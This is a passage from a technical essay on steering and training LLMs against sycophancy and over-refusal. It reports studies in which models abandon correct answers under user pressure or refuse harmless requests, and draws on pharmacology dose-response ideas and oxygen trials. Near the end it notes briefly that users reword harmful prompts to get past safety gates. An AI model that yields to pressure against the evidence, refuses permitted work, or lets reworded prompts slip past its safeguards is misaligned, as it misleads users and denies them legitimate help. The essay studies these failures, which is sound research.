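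The longer limit helped the models correct wrong answers but did not stop them from changing right ones, and Qwen3 4B changed more right answers than before. Of the three net losses, only Qwen3 8B's is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Whether the objection helps depends on where the model starts. If it gets a share a of the questions right, abandons a share k of those answers and repairs a share c of the others, its accuracy changes by

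(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). For OLMo on ARC, the limit is 74 per cent, and the model started at 77 per cent. The same instruction can therefore help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones, even if k and c stay the same.

Very small models do much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pushback made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model change about 266 of 636 correct answers to wrong ones and correct 17 of 136 wrong answers. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were about 283 of 656 and 19 of 136. At these rates, pushback would raise accuracy only for a model that was initially right less than about a quarter of the time.

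Prompts can also make larger models abandon right answers, depending on the wording. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), "Are you sure?" flipped 4 of 20 right answers from GPT-5.2, a sample so small that the true rate could be from about 6 to 44 per cent. A critique of the model's reasoning flipped none, unless it also said the model's earlier answer was incorrect.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review and revise their own answers, using prompts that raised no objection to them. Most scores rose. The gains were most reliable on logic puzzles where a model can check whether a solution works. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed wrong answers to right ones on 18 per cent of all the puzzles and never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75 per cent but changed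 right answers to wrong ones on 13.25 per cent.

A net gain can occur despite heavy losses among the compliant inputs. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Haiku first got 11 per cent of the questions right and then changed about three quarters of those correct answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose to 13.5 per cent, because it corrected slightly more answers than it lost. Many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, so the losses are partly regression to the mean.

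Some reported gains may also be artefacts of grading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 12 billion parameters, most apparent self-correction occurs because the second answer is in a format the grading software can read. Lee avoided this problem by reading probabilities.

### Instructions against sycophancy

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gives results for the two system messages mentioned earlier, the gentle one (labelled *reflective*) and an *assertive* one that tells the model not to change its answer merely because the user pushes back. The first row of the table shows how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user doubted it or suggested a wrong one. The other rows show accuracy on questions with no user claim, where there was no sycophancy to correct. All figures are percentages.

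| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: no message | Reflective | Assertive | Qwen 2.5 7B: no message | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded to the user | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 57.7 | 52.4 |
| TriviaQA | 62.4 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.4 | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

On Qwen, the reflective message reduced yielding by only three points but lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 17 on TriviaQA. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, barely changed, so lost knowledge alone does not explain the drops. The messages may have changed how the models answered, for example by encouraging hedged replies that the grader rejected. Forceful wording does not amount to a higher dose either, since the gentler message had a much larger effect on Llama. Lee's instruction to Qwen3 4B not to change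 its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

An instruction against sycophancy can overshoot by making a model doubt correct answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports the effect of such an instruction on questions accompanied by a user's mistaken belief. With reasoning switched off, the instruction changed 21.8 per cent of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9 per cent of Doubao's to "uncertain". In these cases, the models had already resisted the user's belief without the instruction. The instruction also reduced errors that matched the user's belief, but by at most 6.5 percentage points in any setting.

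### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google paused a Gemini app feature that generated images of people, three weeks after launching it. Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), says the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see more than one ethnicity.

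The tuning did not account for requests that already specified who should appear. Raghavan's examples include "a white veterinarian with a dog" and people in particular historical contexts. A varied cast improves the picture when a request leaves that choice open, but it makes the picture wrong for requests like these. Raghavan also says the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

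Raghavan's account gives no error rates, and "tuning" could mean training, added instructions or both. Either way, his explanation implies that the push for diversity should have depended on the request. Reducing it for every request would have brought back the original problem.

### Training models to resist pressure

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* is the fullest test of this problem in training. It separates changing an answer under pressure from changing it because of evidence. When the model answers correctly, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" The *yielding rate* is the share of right answers that the model then abandons. When the model answers incorrectly, it receives a note containing real evidence, and the *updating rate* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

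The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions that covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and mathematics problems (AQuA). Before any intervention, average yielding ranged from 17 per cent for Qwen3 8B to 74 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, and average updating ranged from 54 to 64 per cent. Updating was lower when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion.

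They then trained the models with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. One version used only pairs that favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, and a joint version added pairs that favoured accepting evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The goal is for yielding to fall and updating to rise.

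| Dataset | Pressure pairs only: yielding | Pressure pairs only: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The model learned to resist pressure that came without evidence on fact-checking tasks, but it also largely stopped responding to evidence. Joint training fixed this but made the model yield more often on mathematics.

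Training on pressure pairs reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of four models and their datasets, but at least one measure of updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Joint training still produced a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations. These counts include falls of any size, and the TruthfulQA test had only 120 questions, so a fall of a point or two on that test may come from a single answer. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are better evidence. The trade-off also appeared with steering and with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

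The pressure pairs seem to have come entirely from inputs on which the models already resisted pressure. The reported rates imply that Llama 3.1 had already kept 336 right answers under pressure on the training questions, which equals its number of pressure pairs. For the other three models, the two numbers differ by at most three. Training on behaviour that the model already showed therefore changed its behaviour on other inputs, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best before training, became more likely to yield on all four datasets.

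*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a similar test with weaker evidence. After a model answered wrongly, the user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models trained only to distrust users tended to reject the suggestion, while models trained with a method that targeted the reasoning itself accepted it 65 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

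### Why resisting pressure and accepting evidence are hard to separate

The rational-updating researchers looked for a cause of the trade-off by ranking neurons and attention heads by their contribution to yielding and to updating. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. The average activation shifts for the two behaviours pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84.

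These measurements probably overstate the connection. The researchers compared both behaviours with a run that had no second message, so a neuron that reacts to any follow-up would appear on both lists. The cosine similarities are even weaker evidence. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the measurement after shuffled labels also gave 0.6 to 0.9.

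*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* provides firmer evidence because it reports the effect of changing the model. The researchers set 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported deference to users. In Llama 3.1 8B, a user's correct suggestion raised the log-odds of the right answer by 5.9 before the change and by 3.0 after it. For a reliable source, the effect fell from 6.1 to 2.9, even though no examples of such sources were used to choose the weights. Scores on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal. When the researchers chose weights using only reliable sources, 30 to 39 per cent of them matched the deference weights, compared with about 1 per cent of weights chosen for factual recall.

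### Refusals after safety training

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the best-known side effect of safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models show pronounced over-refusal after such training. R2D, one of the methods it compares, reliably refused harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too.

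Current refusal rates on harmless requests depend heavily on the model and the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a rate of 0.59 per cent on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests leading models on biological research, found that they refused 845 of 4,226 harmless prompts, or 20 per cent. GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of the harmless prompts (58 per cent) than of the borderline ones (52 per cent), so its refusals did not simply rise with risk. Comparisons between finished models cannot separate the effect of training from that of other safeguards.

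Anthropic's figures isolate the effect of a prompt applied to every input. Adding the Claude.ai system prompt raised the share of harmful requests that Sonnet 5 handled safely from 96.65 to 99.20 per cent, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0.59 to 1.54 per cent. If 2 per cent of 10,000 requests were harmful, the prompt would prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause about 93 wrongful refusals. The actual number of wrongful refusals would be lower, because most ordinary requests are less sensitive than those in the test.

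Safety does not require high over-refusal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found an average over-refusal rate of 11.9 per cent. Across models, there was almost no correlation between refusing harmless instructions and carrying out harmful ones (−0.10). If safer models were safer because they refused everything more readily, the correlation would be strongly negative.

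### Objectives that ease off

Some training objectives push less on an example once it complies. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the wanted one probability p, or log-odds l. The closest equivalent of a fixed steering vector is a penalty of −l, which pushes the log-odds up equally hard on every example. Other objectives vary the push:

- *Cross-entropy*, −ln p, the usual loss in fine-tuning, pushes in proportion to 1 − p.
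- A *hinge loss*, such as max(0, 2 − l), pushes at full strength until the log-odds reach a margin (here 2, or 88 per cent) and then stops.
- A *focal loss*, such as −(1 − p)² ln p, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks quickly as p rises.
- *Group-relative reinforcement learning* samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the prompt gives no gradient.

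The table shows the push on the log-odds at three starting points. The group-relative method uses eight samples per prompt, and the reward is 1 for the wanted answer and 0 for the other. The last column assumes 49 inputs at 98 per cent for every one at 20 per cent, to match the earlier example in which 2 per cent of inputs were non-compliant.

| Objective | Push at 20% | Push at 80% | Push at 98% | Share of total push from compliant inputs |
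|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 55% |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Focal | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.1% |
| Group-relative (average) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 88% |

Even with cross-entropy, more than half of the total gradient comes from inputs that already comply, because there are so many of them. The share is larger still with the group-relative method, which amplifies rare failures by dividing by the standard deviation. A prompt at 98 per cent compliance gives no gradient 85 per cent of the time, but when one of its eight answers fails, the gradient is 0.33, not much less than the 0.43 for a prompt on which six fail. The method also gives no gradient when all eight answers fail, which happens 92 per cent of the time for a prompt at 1 per cent compliance, so the inputs that most need correcting can receive little correction.

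A *Lagrange multiplier* adjusts one penalty for the whole model. The engineer sets a limit d on the rate of harmful answers, C, and after each round of training updates the penalty λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose the model can avoid one more harmful answer only by wrongly refusing three harmless requests, each of which costs 1. A fixed penalty of 5 per harmful answer makes that exchange worthwhile however rare harmful answers have become. With a limit of 3 per cent, an actual rate of 2 per cent and η = 50, the multiplier falls by 0.5 at each update. After five updates it has dropped from 5 to 2.5, and the exchange no longer pays.

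The multiplier accumulates past errors, like the integral term of a controller, so it can stay high after the model has met the limit. It also responds only to the average, so if a few inputs don't improve and keep the rate above 3 per cent, the penalty will stay high for all the others.

DPO's push also weakens, but according to how far the model has moved since training began. The push on a pair is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(βg)), where g is the rise in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one since training began, and β is a setting. Since g starts at zero for every pair, a pair the model already gets right receives the same initial push as one it gets wrong. With β = 0.1, which the rational-updating researchers used for Qwen, the push halves only when g reaches about 11.

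This may partly explain why DPO made Qwen worse. Another possible reason is that DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred answer can become less likely while the gap widens. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone reduced Qwen's yielding on three of the four datasets.

### Shared weights

A closed gate leaves an activation unchanged, but training can still affect an input whose loss is zero, because training on other inputs changes the weights they share. Suppose the log-odds of disagreeing with the user are w·x, where w is a pair of weights and x describes the input. An input where agreeing would be flattery has x = (2, 1), and one where the user's statement is true has x = (2, −1). A training step that adds (2, 1) to w raises the log-odds of disagreement by 5 on the first input, as intended, but also by 3 on the second. If the model had agreed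 with the true statement 98 per cent of the time, it now agrees about 71 per cent of the time.

If the true statement is in the training set, a hinge loss with a margin of 2 will now produce a corrective gradient. In group-relative training, the statement will produce a gradient again once some of its sampled answers are wrong. Both objectives therefore repair damage after it has occurred, and neither repairs damage to a true statement that the engineer left out of the training set.

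Training can move the log-odds of disagreement in opposite directions on the two inputs. Adding (0, 4) to the weights raises them by 4 on the flattering input and lowers them by 4 on the true statement, whereas a fixed steering vector shifts both activations by the same amount. To find such a change, training needs examples of both kinds of input, including those the model already handles well.

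## What pharmacology contributes and where the comparison fails

The same dose of a drug can help one patient and harm another, depending on each patient's condition beforehand. Steering engineers face a similar problem, and several steering studies have adopted pharmacology's precise terms for it.

### The Emax curve

The standard dose-response formula for a drug is the *Emax curve*:

E = E₀ + Emax·Dⁿ/(EC₅₀ⁿ + Dⁿ)

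Here E is the response at dose D, E₀ is the response without the drug, and Emax is the largest change the drug can produce. EC₅₀ is the dose that produces half of that change, and n, the *Hill parameter*, sets how steeply the response rises. Wang, Zhang and Tiwari (2025), in *The benefit of dose-exposure-response modeling in the estimation of dose-response relationship*, note that, apart from its minimum and maximum, this can be rewritten as a logistic curve. The fraction equals σ(n(ln D − ln EC₅₀)), so the logarithm of the dose replaces the dose itself, which is the input in the two-answer model of steering.

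*Potency* describes how small a dose is enough, so a drug with a lower EC₅₀ is more potent. *Efficacy* is the most the drug can achieve at any dose (Emax). The table applies both terms to the two-answer model with m = 1, where EC₅₀ is the dose that achieves half of the possible gain. This is not quite the dose that brings the input to 50 per cent.

| Starting probability of the wanted answer | Largest possible gain | Dose for half of that gain |
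|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 points | 4.6 |
| 20% | 80 points | 1.8 |
| 98% | 2 points | 0.7 |

The vector is most potent on the compliant input, where it has almost no efficacy. An engineer who compared only EC₅₀ values could conclude that this input responds best to steering.

A *therapeutic window* is the range of doses that are high enough to help but low enough to avoid unacceptable harm. Finding it requires two curves, one for benefit and one for harm. Suppose both have n = 2, with an EC₅₀ of 2 for benefit and 15 for harm. A dose of 4 achieves 80 per cent of the possible benefit, and a dose of 5 causes 10 per cent of the possible harm. If a doctor requires at least that much benefit and accepts at most that much harm, the window runs from 4 to 5. A patient with nothing to gain has no window, because no dose reaches the required benefit.

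### The same vector in chat and in agents

Engineers usually choose a steering strength using single chat messages, but many models now act as *agents*, carrying out tasks over several turns and calling tools such as web search. Suppose steering can raise refusals by up to 80 percentage points in both settings, with n = 2, but EC₅₀ is 4 in chat and 2 in agents.

| Dose | Effect in chat (points) | Effect in agents (points) | Ratio |
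|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 75.3 | 78.8 | 1.05 |

A researcher who tested only a dose of 2 would report that steering is two and a half times as effective in agents as in chat. At a dose of 16, the effects would be almost the same. But agents need half the chat dose for any given effect. If the agents' curve were also less steep, with n = 1, the ratio of the effect in agents to the effect in chat would be 0.94 at a dose of 16, and steering would seem weaker in agents.

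Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured dose-response curves on real models. Pinto built refusal vectors from chat prompts and used them to push models towards or away from refusal. The models received the same 200 instructions in two settings, as plain chat messages and inside an agent format with dummy tools. Pinto required at least five doses in each setting, covering at least a fourfold range on both sides of EC₅₀, and fitted a four-parameter S-shaped curve to the results from each. The study covers eight combinations of model and direction, which Pinto calls cells, across six models.

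| Model | Push | EC₅₀ in chat | EC₅₀ in agents | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Towards refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Towards refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Towards refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Towards refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |
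| Starling 7B | Away from refusal | 7.3 | 6.9 | Excluded |
| OLMo 2 7B | Towards refusal | 16.7 | 37.1 | Excluded |

In agents, Gemma reached half its maximum effect at 62 per cent of the dose required in chat. An engineer who reused the chat EC₅₀ for a Gemma agent would therefore give 1.6 times the dose needed for that effect. For a Llama agent, the chat EC₅₀ would be too low. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the difference between chat and agents is too small to distinguish from chance.

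Pinto also calculated the ratio of effects at each dose for five of the cells, leaving out Gemma, which was added later. In all five, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Qwen 2.5 7B pushed towards refusal, it ranged from 10 down to 0.84. Llama at a dose of 9 and Qwen at a dose of 53 had nearly equal ratios, 1.00 and 1.04, although their EC₅₀ values had shifted in opposite directions. The ratio at a single dose therefore cannot show whether a setting has changed a vector's potency or its efficacy.

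The curves in the two settings levelled off within about one percentage point of each other, but Pinto does not conclude that efficacy was equal. When a vector pushes away from refusal, the curve levels off when no refusals are left, however many there were at the start.

### A collapsed curve and a failed prediction

The largest upward shift in the table, for OLMo pushed towards refusal, came from incoherent output. The curve was fitted only to coherent answers, which made up 23 per cent of the agent's answers at a dose of 30 and 2 of 200 at 43. Among these, the effect on refusal was close to its maximum at 30 and close to zero at 43. Two answers were too few to estimate the uncertainty, but the fitting software treated that point as highly precise. It fitted a falling curve with an EC₅₀ of 37, a dose that Pinto never ran. The measured responses crossed the halfway mark at a lower dose in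 agents than in chat, so the two methods gave shifts in opposite directions.

Pinto had earlier set a rule that excluded this cell and Starling's. It rejects any cell whose EC₅₀ is above the dose at which the vector separates the two settings no better than random vectors do. Without the OLMo cell, only Llama provides evidence of upward shifts. When Pinto also dropped Llama's highest doses, the uncertainty range for its shift just included zero. But the rule makes upward shifts harder to detect, so they may occur in more than one cell in six.

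Pinto defends the direction of the shifts more than their size, because the estimated size varied up to threefold with the formula used for the curve. The comparison also changed more than the format, since only the chat prompt included an instruction that encouraged compliance. Pinto planned an experiment to find the cause by editing the agent format, but did not run it.

Some of Pinto's predictions failed. Before testing Gemma, Pinto predicted that its EC₅₀ would be higher in agents than in chat, but it was lower. The prediction was based on a measure that had perfectly ranked the shifts of the four or five earlier models. Pinto also expected some cells to hit a ceiling that made the ratio impossible to calculate while EC₅₀ remained measurable, but found none.

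A further result counts against schemes that set the dose from an input's starting position. Before any steering, Llama's activations were closer to refusal in agents than in chat. A formula based on starting position and activation length predicted that agents would need about 60 per cent of the chat dose, but they needed 121 per cent. The formula failed in three of the five cells. Pinto's curves pool all the prompts, so they do not show how the shift affects prompts that already complied.

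### Responses that do not level off

The Emax curve rises towards a plateau and never falls, but many steering curves eventually fall. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B along five traits. Each test gave the model 50 tasks, with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user a question. The table shows three of the traits. "Actions" is the average number of tool calls per task, excluding questions to the user, and "no calls" is the percentage of tasks in which the model used no tools, which Yap treats as a sign of incoherence.

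| Multiplier | Autonomy: actions | Autonomy: no calls | Tool use: actions | Tool use: no calls | Deference: actions | Deference: no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% | 0.44 | 58% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% | 1.22 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% | 0.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

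Yap distinguishes three patterns:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect rose to a peak and then collapsed.
- Eagerness to use tools changed abruptly. Moderate doses left more tasks without any tool call, but at a multiplier of 3 the model made many calls, 88 per cent of them web searches.
- For persistence and risk-taking, the vectors only suppressed behaviour. The model asked the user fewer questions but did not act more in their place.

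The therapeutic window differed between traits. The autonomy vector worked at doses of 2 and 3 but had collapsed by 5, while the deference vector worked only at 2. The abrupt change in tool use is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from a single dose and the number of actions rose at every step. The trait names are also misleading, since even the deference vector mainly made the model ask less and act more.

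Smaller models have similar limits. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a point where the behaviour flips, a "sweet spot", and a point of collapse. In Qwen 2.5 models, fairly strong steering towards an emotion also produced Chinese words for that emotion, which a filter that checks only one language could miss.

An average curve can also hide how individual inputs respond. Pharmacologists distinguish *graded* responses, such as a fall in blood pressure, from *quantal* ones, such as falling asleep, which either happen or do not. Suppose ten inputs each switch abruptly to the new behaviour, one at each dose from 1 to 10. The average rises steadily and reaches half its maximum at 5, yet no input shows half the effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most steered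 answers either stayed on topic or went completely off topic. The dose that brought the average quality score down to 30 out of 100 varied so much between steering features that the researchers estimated it separately for each.

### Units, exposure and placebos

Unlike a milligram, which is the same for every patient, a unit of steering strength depends on the model. Kelkar and colleagues tested doses ten times larger on Gemma 2 27B than on Qwen 3 32B because Qwen's activation vectors are shorter. In Pinto's six accepted cells, the largest chat EC₅₀ was 479 times the smallest. Dividing each EC₅₀ by the typical length of the model's activation vectors, as a doctor might adjust a dose for body weight, reduced the spread to 22-fold. Without the Gemma cell, the adjusted spread was only 2.7-fold, so the correction seemed to work for the other five cells but not for Gemma.

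Two patients of the same weight can have different amounts of a drug in the blood. Pharmacologists therefore measure *exposure*, such as the drug's concentration in the blood, and model how dose affects exposure separately from how exposure affects response. Wang and colleagues show that this usually gives more precise estimates when the response curve is S-shaped. But high exposure can look more dangerous than it is, because elderly patients may clear a drug slowly and also face a higher risk of certain events for unrelated reasons.

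The nearest equivalent to drug exposure in steering is how far the activation has moved. Pinto found that each unit of dose moved Llama's activations 19 per cent further in agents than in chat. Exposure measured this way does not explain the shift, because it implies that agents should have needed a smaller dose than chat, and they needed a larger one.

A random vector of the same length serves as a placebo, although it is not inert. Random vectors lowered the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by an average of 0.15 on Gemma and 0.76 on Qwen at the doses Kelkar and colleagues used for their critical personas, such as "Skeptic". Part of the benefit on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

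### Oxygen for patients who do not lack it

The closest medical parallel to steering an input that already complies is treating a patient who doesn't have the deficit the treatment corrects. Doctors have given oxygen to heart-attack patients for more than a century because they expected it to protect heart muscle starved of blood. Many of these patients already have normal oxygen levels.

The AVOID trial, described by Nehme, Stub and Bernard (2016), compared oxygen with room air in 441 patients with a severe type of heart attack. All had an oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, of at least 94 per cent at the start. One group breathed 8 litres of oxygen a minute, while the other received oxygen only if saturation fell below 94 per cent.

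A much larger Swedish trial, DETO2X-AMI, later randomly assigned 6,629 patients with an oxygen saturation of 90 per cent or more to room air or to 6 litres of oxygen a minute for 6 to 12 hours (Hofmann, James and colleagues, 2017, *Oxygen therapy in suspected acute myocardial infarction*).

| Trial and outcome | Routine oxygen | No routine oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| AVOID: median heart damage on a scan at six months | 20.3 g | 13.1 g |
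| AVOID: another heart attack in hospital | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| AVOID: death in hospital | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| DETO2X-AMI: death within a year | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| DETO2X-AMI: readmission with a heart attack within a year | 3.8% | 3.3% |

AVOID suggests harm, but not consistently. Only 139 patients had the scan, and one of the trial's two main blood markers of heart damage showed no significant difference. Fewer patients died with oxygen (4 against 10), although chance could explain that gap. The Swedish trial found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions, but its result is compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to a fifth more. Kulkarni points out that the researchers had planned for a death rate of 14 per cent in the control group, so the trial could not detect a small difference.

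*Investigating Disturbances of Oxygen Homeostasis* reports neither benefit nor harm from oxygen in SOCCER, another trial of heart-attack patients with normal oxygen levels. According to Healio's *Supplemental high-flow oxygen not beneficial for suspected ACS* (2019), a New Zealand trial of nearly 41,000 patients found no difference in deaths within 30 days between a high-oxygen protocol and a conservative one. The high-oxygen protocol gave oxygen regardless of saturation, so the result averages over patients who needed oxygen and patients who did not, much as most steering evaluations average over all inputs.

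Oxygen brought no clear benefit to patients who did not lack it, and the larger trials did not confirm the damage seen in AVOID. The trials therefore do not establish that treating the healthy does harm. Their results were still enough to change European guidelines, which in 2017 advised against routine oxygen for heart-attack patients with a saturation above 90 per cent. The evidence that steering harms compliant inputs is stronger, at least for some vectors and doses.

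These trials compared oxygen with little or none, so they give little evidence about the shape of the dose-response curve. *Association of Flow Rate of Prehospital Oxygen Administration and Clinical Outcomes* compares several doses in 1,842 South Korean patients with severe brain injuries and no oxygen shortage. Death rates were 35 per cent without oxygen, 32 per cent at low flow, 40 per cent at medium flow and 41 per cent at high flow. Among patients with a saturation of at least 99 per cent, low flow was associated with 31 per cent lower odds of death and high flow with 33 per cent higher odds.

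This resembles the compliant business-plan input, which improved with a small dose and got worse with a large one. But nobody assigned the oxygen doses at random, and ambulance crews may have given more to sicker patients. Low flow also appeared to help patients with the highest saturation more than those at 94 to 98 per cent, the opposite of what we would expect if the benefit depended on need.

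### Dosing to a measured level

Doctors can also *titrate* oxygen, adjusting the flow until blood oxygen saturation reaches a target. This matters in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease in which too much oxygen can cause carbon dioxide to build up in the blood. *Effect of high flow oxygen on mortality in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (Austin, Wills and colleagues, 2010) compared titrated with high-flow oxygen in 405 ambulance patients in Tasmania. According to NEJM Clinician, 4 per cent of patients died with titrated oxygen and 9 per cent with high-flow oxygen. Among the 214 patients with confirmed COPD, the rates were 2 and 9 per cent.

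No one had reproduced this result when Danish researchers wrote *Standard vs. targeted oxygen therapy prehospitally for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (STOP-COPD)*, the protocol for a trial of 1,888 patients with a target saturation of 88 to 92 per cent. The Tasmanian comparison also does not show why titration reduced deaths. Titration responds to each patient and uses less oxygen overall than high flow, so a low fixed flow might have prevented some of the same deaths. Comparisons of adaptive steering with a badly chosen fixed dose have the same weakness.

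Repeated measurement also catches patients whose condition changes. In the Swedish heart-attack trial, every patient started with adequate oxygen, but 7.7 per cent of those breathing room air later developed a shortage, compared with 1.9 per cent of those on oxygen. A single check at the start would have missed these patients. Likewise, a gate that reads only the prompt cannot detect a model that begins an answer honestly and becomes sycophantic halfway through.

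Titration works because a clip on the finger measures something close to the deficit itself, which a projection may not.

### Where the comparison fails

The body removes drugs over time, but no comparable process removes a steering vector. Wang and colleagues give the average blood concentration of a drug taken repeatedly as F·D/(Cl·τ), where D is the dose, F is the fraction of it that reaches the blood, Cl is the rate of clearance and τ is the time between doses. A patient who clears the drug half as fast therefore has twice the average concentration. A vector acts directly, and at full strength, only on the tokens to which the software adds it. Its influence can still persist, because later tokens depend on the words already written and on stored results from earlier tokens. Pinto's software recomputed the whole conversation at every turn, so its results do not depend on such storage.

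Drug and steering effects also level off at high doses for different reasons. A drug's effect levels off once the drug occupies most of its receptors, the molecules it binds to. A steering curve levels off because normalisation removes the prompt's influence, so the output at the plateau may be gibberish rather than the strongest form of the target behaviour. An Emax curve fitted to data that include this plateau can produce an EC₅₀ as meaningless as OLMo's.

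Doctors cannot observe the same heart attack both with and without oxygen. Hofmann and colleagues counted 166 deaths with oxygen and 168 without, but those totals would look the same if oxygen did nothing or if it saved some patients and killed as many others. Results were similar across the trial's subgroups, which makes large opposing effects less likely but does not show whether oxygen helped or harmed each patient. Engineers have a large advantage here because they can run every prompt with and without steering, then count how many answers steering fixed and how many it made worse. If the model samples its answers at random, they need to run each prompt several times each way, but they still don't need a separate control group.

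The engineer can also change the dose at every token, far faster than a doctor could usefully change a drug. That helps only if the behaviour can still change. In Yap's experiments, the autonomy vector at a multiplier of 2 raised the number of actions per task from 0.30 to 2.10 when applied to both the prompt and the answer, and to 1.16 when applied to the prompt alone. Applying it to the answer alone barely changed the number, at 0.32. Yap concludes that whether this model asks or acts is determined while it processes the prompt. The result covers one trait in one model with an unusual architecture, but in such a case a controller that responds only to errors in the answer would act too late.

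Finally, patients rarely try to defeat their treatment, but some users reword harmful prompts to get past a gate. A test on typical prompts therefore predicts results on later prompts less reliably than a trial on typical patients predicts results in later patients. Antibiotics are a closer parallel, because bacteria can evolve resistance to a dose that worked in trials.

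## Setting and testing strength across inputs

Choosing a dose means deciding how many good answers to risk for each bad one corrected. That depends on how common each kind of input is, how often the dose changes the answer, and how much each change matters. The net value of a dose α is a sum over groups of inputs:

V(α) = Σ f·[c(α)·b − s(α)·h]

For each group, f is its share of all inputs, c(α) is the share of the group that dose α corrects, and b is the value of a correction. s(α) is the share of the group that the dose spoils, and h is the harm of a spoiled answer. Two groups, compliant and non-compliant, are often enough, but an engineer might treat medical questions as a separate group because a spoiled answer there does more harm.

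### Weighing corrections against spoiled answers

Suppose 200 of 10,000 inputs are non-compliant. The table compares three doses and gives net value in spoiled answers. The last three columns differ in how many spoiled answers one correction is worth.

| Dose | Corrected | Spoiled | Net value if worth 1 | If worth 5 | If worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 (30%) | 20 (0.2%) | +40 | +280 | +1,180 |
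| 1 | 120 (60%) | 98 (1%) | +22 | +502 | +2,302 |
| 2 | 150 (75%) | 588 (6%) | −438 | +162 | +2,412 |
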